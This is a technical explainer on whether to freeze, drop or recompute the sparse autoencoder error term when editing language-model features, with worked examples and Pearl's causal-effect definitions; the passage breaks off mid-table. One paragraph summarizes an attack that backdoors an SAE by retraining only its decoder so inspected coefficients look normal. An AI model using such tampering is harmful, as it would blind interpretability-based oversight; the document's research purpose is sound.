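# Freezing or Recomputing the Sparse Autoencoder Error Term When Editing Activations

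## Sparse autoencoders and the part of an activation they leave out

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that approximates an activation, part of the internal state of a larger network, as a sum of a few features. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks arrive at their outputs, use SAEs to look for features in language models that represent something a person can name, such as French text or a mention of a dog. The approximation is almost never exact, and the difference between the activation and the sum, called the error term, is often too large to ignore. To learn what a feature does, a researcher changes its strength and observes the model's output. The researcher must also decide whether to keep the error term at its old value, drop it, or recompute it after the change. Published methods differ on this choice, which affects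 what an experiment can show about cause and effect.

### Layers and the residual stream

A transformer, the usual kind of language model, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each into a vector of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In the standard picture, set out by Li and Subramani (2026) in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, each token position has a running vector, the residual stream, that serves as a shared channel through the whole model. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from other positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on one position at a time. Both take the residual stream as input and add their output to it. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a probability for every possible next token.

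Because the layers' outputs add up, a change at layer 3 reaches layer 20 both directly, as part of the sum, and through everything that layers 4 to 19 compute from it.

An activation is the vector a network holds at one layer and one token position. It can be the residual stream, or the output of the attention heads or of the MLP before the model adds it to the stream. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on all three in every layer of Pythia-70M, a small open model that much of this literature uses for experiments.

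Interpreting an activation one neuron at a time rarely works, because a single neuron tends to respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) review this theory in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* and add that, in practice, nobody knows a trained network's features in advance. Researchers have to estimate them, and an SAE is one way to do that.

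### The decomposition

An SAE learns a dictionary of directions, usually many more than the activation has dimensions. Marks and colleagues used 64 times as many. Each direction is a feature, and the SAE gives each feature a coefficient that measures how strongly it is present. For an activation $x$,

$$x = \underbrace{\sum_i c_i(x)\, d_i + b}_{\text{reconstruction } \hat{x}} + \varepsilon(x)$$

where $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $c_i(x)$ its coefficient, $b$ a fixed bias vector and $\varepsilon(x)$ the error term. The equation holds for any SAE, good or bad, because it defines $\varepsilon(x)$ as whatever remains when one subtracts the reconstruction from the activation.

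The coefficients come from the encoder, the first half of the SAE. It multiplies the activation by a matrix and adds a bias, which gives every feature a score. An activation rule then turns scores into coefficients and sets most of them to zero. Three rules are common, and McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, a release of SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models, define them side by side:

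- ReLU keeps every positive score and zeroes the rest. Training adds a penalty on the size of the coefficients to keep most of them at zero.
- TopK keeps the $k$ largest scores.
- JumpReLU gives each feature its own learned threshold, and keeps a score only if it exceeds that threshold.

Suppose four features score 3.0, 1.2, 0.4 and −0.5. ReLU keeps the first three, TopK with $k = 2$ keeps the first two, and JumpReLU with every threshold at 1.5 keeps only the first. A feature is called active if its coefficient is nonzero. Few features are active in practice. Li (2026) notes in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* that the public TopK SAEs for Pythia-70M keep 16 of 32,768 features at each position.

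The rule also affects the error term. Under ReLU, a feature's coefficient grows smoothly from zero as its score turns positive. Under TopK or JumpReLU, a tiny change in the activation can make the coefficient jump from zero to the cutoff. The reconstruction jumps with it but the activation does not, so the error term must jump by the same amount in the opposite direction.

An error term can arise in several ways. The dictionary may have no direction for something the model represents, the activation rule may have zeroed a weakly present feature, or an active feature's coefficient may be too small. The last is a known fault of early ReLU SAEs, whose training penalty shrinks the coefficients of active features. Suppose a two-dimensional activation is $(3, 1)$ and the SAE has no bias and a single feature along the first axis. If the encoder gives that feature a coefficient of 2.8, the reconstruction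 is $(2.8, 0)$ and the error term is $(0.2, 1)$. The dictionary cannot express the 1 because it has no feature along the second axis. The 0.2 lies along the feature's own direction, so the error term includes a little of what the feature is supposed to capture.

### Transcoders

An SAE reconstructs an activation at one place in the model. A transcoder also has an encoder and a decoder, but it takes the input of an MLP and predicts the MLP's output. It can therefore stand in for the MLP's computation, which an SAE cannot do. McDougall and colleagues point out that transcoders are attractive for tracing mechanisms because the direct connections between their features become linear, and easy to add up, once a researcher holds the attention patterns fixed.

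Transcoders come in two main forms, which *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) contrasts. A per-layer transcoder predicts the output of the one MLP whose input it takes. A cross-layer transcoder lets a feature at one layer contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all subsequent ones. In the version that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used in *Circuit Tracing*, work from the AI company Anthropic, the predicted MLP output at layer $\ell$ is

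$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W^{\ell' \to \ell}_{\text{dec}}\, a^{\ell'}$$

where $a^{\ell'}$ lists the coefficients of the features at layer $\ell'$ and the matrix $W^{\ell' \to \ell}_{\text{dec}}$ holds the directions along which those features contribute to layer $\ell$. The error term is the true MLP output minus this prediction, $y^{\ell} - \hat{y}^{\ell}$. This has a practical consequence. To find a transcoder's error term after an edit, one must run the original MLP on its new input, since the transcoder alone cannot supply the true output.

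The activation rule in a cross-layer transcoder must also determine how many features each layer gets. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pools the scores from all layers and keeps the largest, so layers that are hard to reconstruct can have more active features than easy ones.

### How large the error terms are

The usual yardstick is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), the average squared length of the error term divided by the average squared distance of the activation from its mean $\bar{x}$:

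$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar{x}\rVert^2}$$

A value of zero means perfect reconstruction, and a value of one means the SAE does no better than always predicting the mean. For a transcoder, the same formula applies with the MLP output in place of $x$.

| Source | Dictionary and model | Share left out |
|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues | SAEs, Pythia-70M | 1–15% |
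| Ameisen and colleagues | Cross-layer transcoder, 10 million features, 18-layer model | about 11.5% |
| Ameisen and colleagues | Cross-layer transcoder, 30 million features, Claude 3.5 Haiku | 21.7% |
| Li | Public TopK SAEs, Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M | 6.3–16.5% |
| Li | Public ReLU SAEs, Pythia-70M | 17.4% and 21.7% |
| Li and Subramani | Public JumpReLU SAEs, Gemma-2-2B | 6–53%, depending on layer |
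| Zhuo and colleagues | Cross-layer transcoder, pooled TopK, Qwen3-8B-Base | 27.07% |

The rows are only roughly comparable. Ameisen and colleagues report a "normalized" reconstruction error, which usually means the same ratio. The dictionaries also differ in what they reconstruct and how many features they may use. The Haiku transcoder averages 235 active features per token, summed over all layers, and the Qwen transcoder averages 360.

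FVU compares squared lengths, so it makes the error vector seem shorter than it is. If an SAE leaves out 15% of the variance, its error terms have a typical length of $\sqrt{0.15} \approx 0.39$ times the activation's typical distance from its mean. If it leaves out 1%, the ratio is still 0.1.

The unexplained share of variance also differs between layers, so an average understates it for the worst ones. In Gemma-2-2B, Li and Subramani found 6% of the variance unexplained at layer 0 and 53% at layer 22, measured on their own task prompts. Zhuo and colleagues found that the unexplained share peaked in the middle layers of Qwen3-8B-Base. When every layer had the same ten active features, it was about 5 to 12% in the first few layers, above 40% in layers 15 to 19, and below 4% in the last. Pooling the active features across layers lowered it in the middle layers by only 1.3 to 1.6 percentage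 points. So the effect of an edit early in such a model passes through layers where the transcoder misses around two fifths of the variance in the MLP output.

Even a very low reported error can mislead. In many models, a few dimensions take enormous values at a few token positions, and these "massive activations" put most of the variance along a single direction. An SAE reconstructs that direction almost perfectly, so its overall error is low even if it reconstructs the rest poorly. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained SAEs on Qwen-2.5-7B that explain 99.96% of the total variance but leave 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. The distortion is much smaller for the Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries, whose error outside the dominant direction is about 2.1 times the reported error.

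FVU also doesn't measure how much the missing part matters to the model's output. Later layers may depend heavily on the direction of a short error vector, while a long one may have little effect. McDougall and colleagues therefore also report how much worse the model predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the activation. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) similarly distinguishes how closely a transcoder matches each MLP output from how well the model behaves with all the transcoders in place, and shows that a good result on one measure doesn't guarantee a good result on the other.

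### Interventions

A feature that is active when the model reads a plural noun is correlated with plural nouns, but the model may not use it. To test whether it does, a researcher intervenes by overwriting a value inside the network and letting the computation continue. The researcher first runs the prompt without edits and stores the activations (the clean run), then runs it again with the chosen value overwritten (the edited run). The researcher compares the two runs using an output metric, which is a single number computed from the model's output.

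Marks and colleagues use grammatical agreement as their example. The clean prompt is "The teacher", and the metric $m$ is the log probability of "are" minus the log probability of "is". A second prompt, "The teachers", supplies the value to write in. For any quantity $a$ inside the model, they define its effect as

$$m\big(x_{\text{clean}} \mid \text{do}(a = a_{\text{patch}})\big) - m(x_{\text{clean}})$$

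Here $x_{\text{clean}}$ is the whole clean prompt, although $x$ stood for an activation above, and $a_{\text{patch}}$ is the value $a$ takes on the second prompt. The do-notation, which comes from Judea Pearl's work on causal inference, means that the researcher has set $a$ directly, overriding the value the earlier layers would have produced. If the difference is large and positive, changing $a$ alone pushes the model towards the plural verb.

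One must also choose what value to write in. Zero ablation sets the quantity to zero. Mean ablation uses its average over a set of prompts, often with a separate average for each token position. A counterfactual value comes from a matched prompt, as with the teachers. Li and Subramani observe that zero is arbitrary for a whole attention head or MLP, since nothing makes it a neutral state. Zero is easier to defend for an SAE feature, because the feature is inactive on most text. The choice may not matter much in practice. When Li and Subramani repeated their experiments on attention heads and MLPs with mean ablation, the drops in accuracy correlated at 0.97 with those under zero ablation in their main setting. One can also scale a coefficient, for example to half or several times its value.

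### Two questions about the error term

An instruction such as $\text{do}(c_i = 0)$ sets one coefficient but does not specify what happens to $\varepsilon$. The later layers take a complete activation as input, so $\varepsilon$ needs a value too.

The question comes up first at the edited layer, where the researcher changes the feature and must build an activation from the new coefficients. One option is to freeze the error term, adding back its value from the clean run. Another is to drop it and pass on only the edited reconstruction. The edited run then differs from the clean run in both the feature and the missing error. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026), a study of image features, warns that the reconstruction error then mixes with the intended edit. The error term at this layer comes from an activation the model computed before the edit, so the edit has not influenced it.

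An edit changes the activations at later layers, so an SAE applied there generally gives different coefficients and a different error term. A researcher who describes such a layer in terms of features can recompute the error term from the new activation, or freeze it at its value from the unedited run and let only the features change. Recomputing lets the edit also act through the part of the activation that the dictionary misses, which freezing prevents.

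A feature that affects the output mostly through later error terms will look important if those terms are recomputed and weak if they are frozen. In Li's test on verb agreement, the method that better predicted changes in the next layer's coefficients was worse at predicting the model's output. This happened because the test froze that layer's error term at its old value. In the model itself, the error term also changes, which offsets part of the change in the features.

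## The error term at the edited layer

At the edited layer, a researcher has one activation $x$, the coefficients and error term that the SAE gives for it, and a new value for one coefficient. Let $c_k$ be the old coefficient of the edited feature and $c_k'$ the new one. The edited reconstruction differs from the old one only along that feature's direction:

$$\hat{x}' = \hat{x} + (c_k' - c_k)\, d_k$$

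What the later layers receive depends on what the researcher adds to $\hat{x}'$.

### Four procedures

Freezing adds the error term from the clean run, $\varepsilon = x - \hat{x}$:

$$\hat{x}' + \varepsilon = \hat{x} + (c_k' - c_k)\, d_k + (x - \hat{x}) = x + (c_k' - c_k)\, d_k$$

The reconstruction, including its bias, cancels, leaving the original activation plus one multiple of the feature's direction. A researcher who freezes the error term therefore never has to compute it, and the quality of the rest of the reconstruction doesn't affect the result. Setting $c_k' = c_k$ gives back $x$ exactly.

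The same edit appears in papers under several formulas. Zeroing a feature subtracts $c_k d_k$ from the activation, scaling its coefficient by $\gamma$ adds $(\gamma - 1)\, c_k d_k$, and clamping it to a fixed value $v$ adds $(v - c_k)\, d_k$. All of these formulas freeze the error term, even in papers that never mention an error term.

Dropping passes on the edited reconstruction alone:

$$\hat{x}' = x + (c_k' - c_k)\, d_k - \varepsilon$$

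Replacing the activation with only the SAE's edited reconstruction gives the frozen result minus the error term, which is everything the SAE missed. Dropping the error term changes the activation even when the researcher edits nothing, and this change can be larger than the edit, since one feature is usually a small part of the activation.

A third procedure looks like a careful version of freezing but does nothing. The researcher subtracts the edited reconstruction from the original activation, calls the difference the error term, and adds it back:

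$$\hat{x}' + (x - \hat{x}') = x$$

Code can easily compute the error term after overwriting the coefficient, in which case the new error term exactly cancels the edit. The later layers then receive the original activation whatever the new coefficient was. Every feature has a measured effect of zero at every strength, and clamping one to a very large value reveals the bug immediately. The same cancellation can occur when software computes gradients through the sum of the reconstruction and the error term. A stop-gradient, an instruction to treat a quantity as a constant, can prevent it.

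Re-encoding measures an activation $x'$ that the researcher has already edited. Running the encoder again on $x'$ gives new coefficients, which determine a new reconstruction $\hat{x}(x')$ and a new error term, $x' - \hat{x}(x')$. The reconstruction and error add up to $x'$ by definition, so the later layers still receive $x'$. Re-encoding changes only how that vector is divided into features and error.

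### A worked example

Suppose an SAE has no bias and one feature, whose direction is $(1, 0)$, and its encoder computes the feature's coefficient as 0.75 times the activation's first coordinate. For the activation $(2, 1)$, the coefficient is 1.5, the reconstruction is $(1.5, 0)$ and the error term is $(0.5, 1)$. The researcher then sets the coefficient to zero.

| Procedure | Coefficient | Error term | Activation passed on |
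|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 1.5 | (0.5, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Freezing | 0 | (0.5, 1) | (0.5, 1) |
| Dropping | 0 | none | (0, 0) |
| Cancelling | 0 | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Re-encoding the frozen result | 0.375 | (0.125, 1) | (0.5, 1) |

If the whole first coordinate represents the feature's concept, freezing the error term removes only three quarters of it. The encoder underestimated the concept's strength, so the missing 0.5 went into the error term and stays in the edited activation. Re-encoding that activation gives the feature a coefficient of 0.375 instead of zero. A second ablation would leave 0.125 in the first coordinate, and a third about 0.03. To clear the coordinate in one step, the researcher would have to set the coefficient to −0.5, but a ReLU encoder never returns a negative value.

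Dropping does clear it, along with the second coordinate, which the feature has nothing to do with.

Dropping the error term can change an edit's measured effect even if the edited reconstruction is compared with the unedited one instead of with the clean run. The two reconstructions differ by exactly $(c_k' - c_k)\, d_k$, the same step that freezing takes, but the step starts from a different place and later layers are not linear. For example, a neuron in the next layer might add the two coordinates, subtract 1.4, and output the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. With the error term frozen, the ablation lowers the neuron's output from 1.6 to 0.1. Without the error term, the same ablation moves the reconstruction from $(1.5, 0)$ to $(0, 0)$ and lowers the output only from 0.1 to 0, because the neuron was barely active to begin with.

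### When the edited coefficients describe a real encoding

After a frozen-error edit, a researcher would like to say that one feature changed and that everything else stayed as it was. For the SAE's own description of the edited activation, that is true only if

$$E(\hat{x}' + \varepsilon) = c'$$

where $E$ is the encoder and $c'$ the full list of edited coefficients. Encoding the sum must return the coefficients that went into it. If it does, the error term of the edited activation is also $\varepsilon$, because subtracting the same reconstruction leaves the same remainder. If it does not, the edited coefficients and the frozen error term still add up to a perfectly usable activation, but the SAE would describe that activation differently.

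The condition becomes concrete once one writes out the encoder's scores. Feature $i$ has the score $w_i \cdot x + \beta_i$, where $w_i$ is its row of the encoder matrix and $\beta_i$ its bias. If the researcher changes feature $k$ by $\delta = c_k' - c_k$, the score of feature $i$ changes by $\delta\,(w_i \cdot d_k)$. For a ReLU encoder and an edited feature that stays active, the condition therefore has three parts:

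- $w_k \cdot d_k = 1$, so that the feature's own score moves by exactly $\delta$.
- $w_i \cdot d_k = 0$ for every other active feature, so that their scores do not move.
- Every inactive feature's score stays at or below zero.

*Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) calls the first product self-alignment and the second cross-alignment, and points out that cross-alignment is asymmetric. Feature A can disturb feature B's score without B disturbing A's, and comparing the two decoder directions alone doesn't reveal this.

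In the worked example the self-alignment is 0.75. Freezing the error term and setting the coefficient to $c'$ gives a first coordinate of $c' + 0.5$, which the encoder maps to $0.75c' + 0.375$. That equals $c'$ only if $c' = 1.5$, the value the feature already had, so no edit of this feature meets the condition.

Zeroing a feature is generally easier to pass, because the leftover score only has to fall below the encoder's cutoff. A JumpReLU encoder with a threshold of 0.5 would turn the leftover 0.375 into zero, so the ablation would pass even though a quarter of the concept is still in the activation. Ablations are harder to pass with a TopK SAE, because it fills $k$ places whenever enough features have positive scores. When a researcher zeroes one feature, re-encoding gives its place to another feature with a positive score, if there is one, so the new list has $k$ active features instead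 of the $k - 1$ in the edited list.

#### Shrinkage

An encoder can underestimate a feature because its training rewarded it for doing so. *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, a post from the winter of 2023–24, derives the effect from the simplest possible case. A single feature in one dimension has strength 1 when present, the SAE gives it the coefficient $a$, and training minimizes the squared error plus a penalty $\lambda$ on the size of the coefficient, known as an L1 penalty:

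$$(1 - a)^2 + \lambda a$$

The minimum is at $a = 1 - \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the SAE learns a coefficient of 0.75, as in the worked example. For a feature of strength $g > \lambda/2$, the best coefficient is $g - \lambda/2$. The reduction is the same for all such features, so stronger features lose a smaller proportion of their strength. A feature weaker than $\lambda/2$ gets a coefficient of zero.

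Re-encoding detects shrinkage by a constant factor but not by a constant amount. Suppose the encoder subtracts 0.25 from the first coordinate instead of multiplying it by 0.75. On $(2, 1)$ it returns 1.75, and zeroing that with a frozen error term leaves $(0.25, 1)$. Re-encoding the result gives zero, so the edit satisfies the consistency condition even though some of the concept remains.

Real SAEs probably have both. The post describes a second mechanism, regression dilution. Interference from other features adds noise to what the encoder measures, and noise in a regression's input lowers the slope it learns, which gives a multiplier below one. In the post's own SAEs for Pythia-70M, the reconstruction's average length was 84 to 89% of the activation's in five of the six layers and almost 100% in the last. Rescaling each feature without changing its direction removed about 6% of the squared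 error. It also undid about 16% of the rise in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, that came from replacing the activation with the reconstruction. So most of the error in these SAEs was not shrinkage, but shrinkage accounted for a larger share of the rise in perplexity than of the squared error.

Later designs address the cause of shrinkage. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, use one part of the encoder to choose the active features and another to estimate their strength, so that the penalty need not distort the estimate. JumpReLU and TopK encoders control how many features are active without penalizing their size. Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, still list shrinkage as a fault of SAEs with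 the L1 penalty. None of these designs forces $w_k \cdot d_k$ to equal one, so researchers have to measure how much of a feature an ablation leaves behind.

Shrinkage harms ablation much more than it harms steering, in which a researcher increases a feature's activation to change what the model writes. Ablation subtracts the encoder's estimate of the feature, so if that estimate is 25% too low, 25% of the feature remains. Steering usually sets a large value on text where the feature is inactive. The old coefficient is then zero, so the encoder's estimate doesn't affect the size of the edit.

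#### Overlap

Features that point in similar directions break the second part of the condition. Give the activation $(2, 1)$ a different SAE, with two features whose directions are $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, and let the encoder score each by its dot product with the activation. Both coefficients are 2. Zeroing the second feature with a frozen error term gives

$$(2, 1) - 2\,(0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, -0.6)$$

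Re-encoding returns zero for the second feature, as intended, because its self-alignment is one. But the first feature falls from 2 to 0.8, although the researcher did not edit it. The two directions have a dot product of 0.6, so removing 2 units of the second feature lowers the first feature's score by 1.2.

An encoder whose rows differ from the decoder's directions can avoid this for a few features. With the rows $(1, -0.75)$ and $(0, 1.25)$, both features here have a self-alignment of one and a cross-alignment of zero. This is impossible for a whole dictionary with more features than the activation has dimensions. The table of all products $w_i \cdot d_k$ would have to be an identity matrix, whose rank equals the number of features, but the table's rank can't exceed the dimension of the activation. An SAE with 64 times as many features as dimensions therefore relies on biases and cutoffs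 to suppress the stray scores, which works for inactive features but not for features that are active together.

Chaudhry and colleagues reach a related conclusion from the theory of sparse regression. The more alike the directions in a dictionary are, the more abruptly the ideal sparse coefficients change with the activation, and a single-layer encoder can't approximate abrupt changes well. Small edits may then produce large changes in the re-encoded coefficients.

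Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, looked for the same kind of interference in ordinary text. They put up to five adjectives in front of a noun, as in "yellow shovel", and compared the features active on the noun with and without them. Adding adjectives switched off features that were active for the plain noun. If features added up, the shovel's features would have stayed active and some for yellow would have joined them. In a toy model with known features, the features of wide enough SAEs came close to adding up, so overlap doesn't necessarily cause this failure. The evidence about editing is indirect, because an adjective changes what the model computes, whereas an edit changes one vector.

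A concept can also be spread over other features in the dictionary, a fault called feature absorption. Neither freezing nor dropping the error term changes the part of the concept that those features represent.

### What researchers do in practice

Freezing has been the usual choice for steering since Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied SAEs to Claude 3 Sonnet in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. At every token position, they split the residual stream in the middle of the model into reconstruction and error, clamped one feature in the reconstruction, left the error term unchanged, and ran the later layers on the sum. When they clamped the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its highest observed value, the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

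Their SAEs explained at least 65% of the variance. If an SAE left 35% unexplained, the typical error term was about 0.59 times as long as the activation's typical distance from its mean. Dropping a vector of that size could have changed the model's behavior even with no feature clamped, which would have made the effect of the clamp hard to isolate.

The consistency condition is also hard to meet in these experiments. Templeton and colleagues usually had to clamp features outside their observed range to get interesting behavior, and typically tried values between −10 and 10 times the observed maximum. Their ReLU encoder can't return a negative coefficient, so no negative clamp matches a real encoding. Large positive clamps disturb every other feature's score in proportion to $\delta$. The researchers suspected that they needed such extreme values because they moved one feature at a time, while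 in normal text several related features are active together. These problems hardly matter for steering, where the aim is to change the output, but they matter more for learning what the feature does at ordinary strengths.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, follow the same steps on Gemma 2 and list them explicitly: compute the error term, overwrite the chosen coefficient, decode, and add the error term. They tested clamps from 100 to 575 and chose the best strength for each feature. With features selected and labeled using human-tagged Stack Exchange posts, steering came close to a fine-tuning baseline on AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, but did worse than prompting the model.

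Other work from 2026 adds only the feature's change to the activation, without computing the error term. *From Activation to Intervention* scales image features by $\gamma$ in this way to keep the reconstruction error out of the edit. Its formula also allows a negative $\gamma$, which makes the feature's coefficient negative. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) subtracts the contributions of a chosen set of features from the residual stream and, as a control, subtracts those of an equal number of random features. If both runs also dropped the error term, the resulting damage could hide the difference between them. *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* (2026) copies the coefficients of a group of features from one sentence into another and adds the decoded difference to the second sentence's activation.

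Comparisons between SAEs benefit most from keeping the error term. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) trained several SAEs on the same layer of an image encoder, each from a different random starting point, and paired each feature in one SAE with its closest counterpart in another. Li then ablated the two features separately. Across three settings, the encoder's output changed in nearly the same way for between 12% and 70% of the pairs. The SAEs left about 10% of the variance unexplained, and each left out something different. These differences didn't affect the comparison because Li subtracted only the feature's contribution, so both ablations started from the same activation. If Li had dropped the error terms, each ablation would have started from its own SAE's reconstruction.

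One of Li's checks also shows how much a frozen-error edit depends on the encoder. Li shuffled the encoder rows among an SAE's features and left every direction unchanged. Paired features then had identical directions but different coefficients, and no pair passed. The encoder determines the size of an edit along the feature's direction and the positions where the edit applies.

Dropping the error term is the easier option in SAELens, a widely used library for working with SAEs, because keeping it requires switching on `use_error_term`. The library's *Usage Guide* explains that this setting restores the original activation when no feature has been edited, but the guide's ablation examples leave it off. One example zeroes the ten most active features at every position of "The Eiffel Tower is located in" and writes the decoded result back into the model without the error term. Anyone who copies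 the example and compares the output with the clean run measures the combined effect of removing the ten features and the error term.

Using the bare reconstruction makes sense when the question concerns the whole SAE. In *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) replace the activation at one layer with its reconstruction and derive an upper bound on the original model's average prediction loss. The bound is the sum of the model's loss when it runs on a restricted set of features, the change in loss that the reconstruction causes, and a term for new text that needs features outside the set. They obtained bounds better than uniform guessing for GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B. In Llama, the later layers were easier to certify, partly because the layers after them amplified the reconstruction error less. Adding back a frozen error term would make this test pointless,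 since even a useless SAE would then reproduce the model perfectly. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal make no claim about individual features.

Security is another reason. *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes an attack that retrains only the decoder. The coefficients for any given activation stay the same, so inspecting them reveals nothing wrong, but the reconstruction can differ. The attack works in systems that pass the reconstruction to later layers. If the tampered SAE ran with its error term added back, the error term would cancel the tampering and the model would behave normally until someone edited a feature whose direction the attacker had changed.

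## The error term at later layers

After an edit, later layers pass on whole activations without separating features from error terms, so the part of the edit's effect that falls outside an SAE's features also carries forward. If nothing else in the network is changed, it therefore recomputes every later error term implicitly, even at layers with no trained SAE.

Many feature ablations implicitly let the error terms at later layers change. *Decodability is Not Causality* subtracts features at one layer and lets the forward pass continue. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) ablates features linked to in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. It zeroes the features, adds back the edited layer's original error term, and runs the remaining layers as usual. Accuracy fell in all 12 combinations of task and SAE type, each time by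 more than the average drop from ablating random features. Those drops include any effect that passed through later error terms.

A researcher can also recompute a later error term explicitly. Let $x'$ be the later activation in the edited run, $\hat{x}'$ its reconstruction and $e' = x' - \hat{x}'$ its error term. Adding $\hat{x}'$ and $e'$ returns $x'$. This cancellation is correct at a later layer, because the researcher has overwritten nothing there and wants the network's own activation back, but it is a bug at the edited layer.

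Freezing puts the clean run's error term $e$ in place of $e'$:

$$\hat{x}' + e = x' - (e' - e)$$

Freezing the error term at a later layer is a second intervention, because the resulting activation differs from the one the network would compute after the edit by the amount the error term would have changed. This undoes part of the edit's effect and blocks every path from the edit to the output that passes through that error term. At the edited layer, by contrast, freezing leaves everything outside the edited feature's direction unchanged.

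Freezing or recomputing the error term at a later layer affects only what is passed to the layers after it. That layer's own coefficients stay the same, because the encoder computes them from the activation before it is reconstructed. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) describes an experiment that removes one feature's contribution from an MLP output, adds the edited output back into the residual stream, and measures how much a residual stream feature changes. The result would be the same whether the stream's error term was frozen or recomputed.

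### Two routes through one later layer

Suppose the upstream activation that the researcher will edit is $(2, 1)$. The SAE there has one feature, along the first axis, so it reconstructs $(2, 0)$ and leaves an error term of $(0, 1)$. The next layer keeps the first coordinate and adds half of it to the second, so its activation is $(2, 2)$. Its SAE also has one feature along the first axis, so the later reconstruction is $(2, 0)$ and the later error term is $(0, 2)$. The output is the first coordinate of the later activation plus twice the second, which is 6.

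The researcher now zeroes the upstream feature and freezes the upstream error term, so the upstream activation becomes $(0, 1)$. The next layer has nothing to copy, so its activation is also $(0, 1)$ and the output is 2. The edit changes the output by −4.

If the researcher makes the same edit but also freezes the later error term at $(0, 2)$, the later feature still falls to zero, the later activation is $(0, 2)$, and the output is 4, so the measured effect is now −2. The other −2 went through the later error term. The next layer copies half of the upstream feature into a direction for which the later SAE has no feature, so without the freeze, zeroing the upstream feature lowers the later error term from $(0, 2)$ to $(0, 1)$.

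### Total, direct and indirect effects

Statisticians face the same problem when a treatment works in more than one way. In *Direct and Indirect Effects*, a 2001 conference paper, Pearl (2013) uses the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients with headaches take aspirin, which may affect the disease itself or change how well the drug works. Aspirin is a mediator, a variable through which the cause affects the outcome. In the network, the upstream feature corresponds to the drug and the later error term to the aspirin.

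Let $Y(c, e)$ be the output when the upstream coefficient is $c$ and the later error term is $e$. The edit changes the coefficient from $c$ to $c'$. If the network runs freely, the later error term changes from $e$ to $e'$. Pearl's four effects are then:

| Effect | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Total | $Y(c', e') - Y(c, e)$ | 2 − 6 = −4 |
| Controlled direct, at a fixed value $v$ | $Y(c', v) - Y(c, v)$ | −2 for every $v$ |
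| Natural direct | $Y(c', e) - Y(c, e)$ | 4 − 6 = −2 |
| Natural indirect | $Y(c, e') - Y(c, e)$ | 4 − 6 = −2 |

Recomputing the later error term gives the total effect, and freezing it gives the natural direct effect. This effect is direct only in the sense that it bypasses the later error term. It still passes through the later feature, and if the researcher also held that feature fixed, nothing would reach the output.

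The natural indirect effect is how much of the effect the error term carries on its own. To measure it, the researcher leaves the upstream feature unedited and inserts the later error term from the edited run. In the example, this gives a later activation of $(2, 0) + (0, 1) = (2, 1)$ and an output of 4. Few published experiments do this.

A researcher measures the controlled direct effect by setting the mediator to the same value in every case, and the natural direct effect by keeping the mediator at the value each case had before the treatment. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when treated with a drug, and for whom the drug works only together with aspirin. The drug's natural direct effect is zero because this patient took no aspirin before treatment, but its controlled direct effect at a nonzero dose of aspirin is not zero.

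Two other ways of handling a later error term also fit these definitions. If the researcher drops the term from both the edited and the unedited run, the difference between the two outputs is the controlled direct effect at $v = 0$. If the researcher sets the term to its average over many prompts in both runs, the difference is the controlled direct effect at that average. But dropping the term only from the edited run and comparing the output with the clean run gives none of the four effects, because the difference then includes the change caused by removing the error term.

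Natural effects are hard to estimate in medicine because the researcher would have to observe the same patient with and without treatment. Pearl devotes much of the paper to the assumptions under which other data can replace that comparison. With a network, the researcher can run the same prompt any number of times, store every activation, and combine values from different runs, so the difficulty is in deciding which effect answers the question.

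Whether an effect is called indirect or total also depends on what counts as the cause. Marks and colleagues insert a feature's value from a second prompt and, citing Pearl, call the result an indirect effect. They treat the change of prompt as the cause and the feature as the mediator. If the feature is the cause, the same experiment measures its total effect, because everything computed after the feature can change in response.

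### Why the routes need not add up

In the linear example, the natural direct and indirect effects add up to the total. Pearl proves a relation that also holds for nonlinear systems:

$$\text{TE}(c \to c') = \text{NDE}(c \to c') - \text{NIE}(c' \to c)$$

The total effect of an edit is its natural direct effect minus the natural indirect effect of undoing it. In a linear system, undoing a change has exactly the opposite effect of making it, so the total effect is the sum of the edit's natural direct and indirect effects. This may not hold in a nonlinear system, because the effect of a change depends on where it starts.

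Two small changes to the example show how the sum fails. One passes the old output through a neuron that subtracts 3 and returns zero if the result is negative. The other caps the old output at 4.

| Upstream coefficient | Later error term | Linear output | Neuron that subtracts 3 | Output capped at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | clean run | 6 | 3 | 4 |
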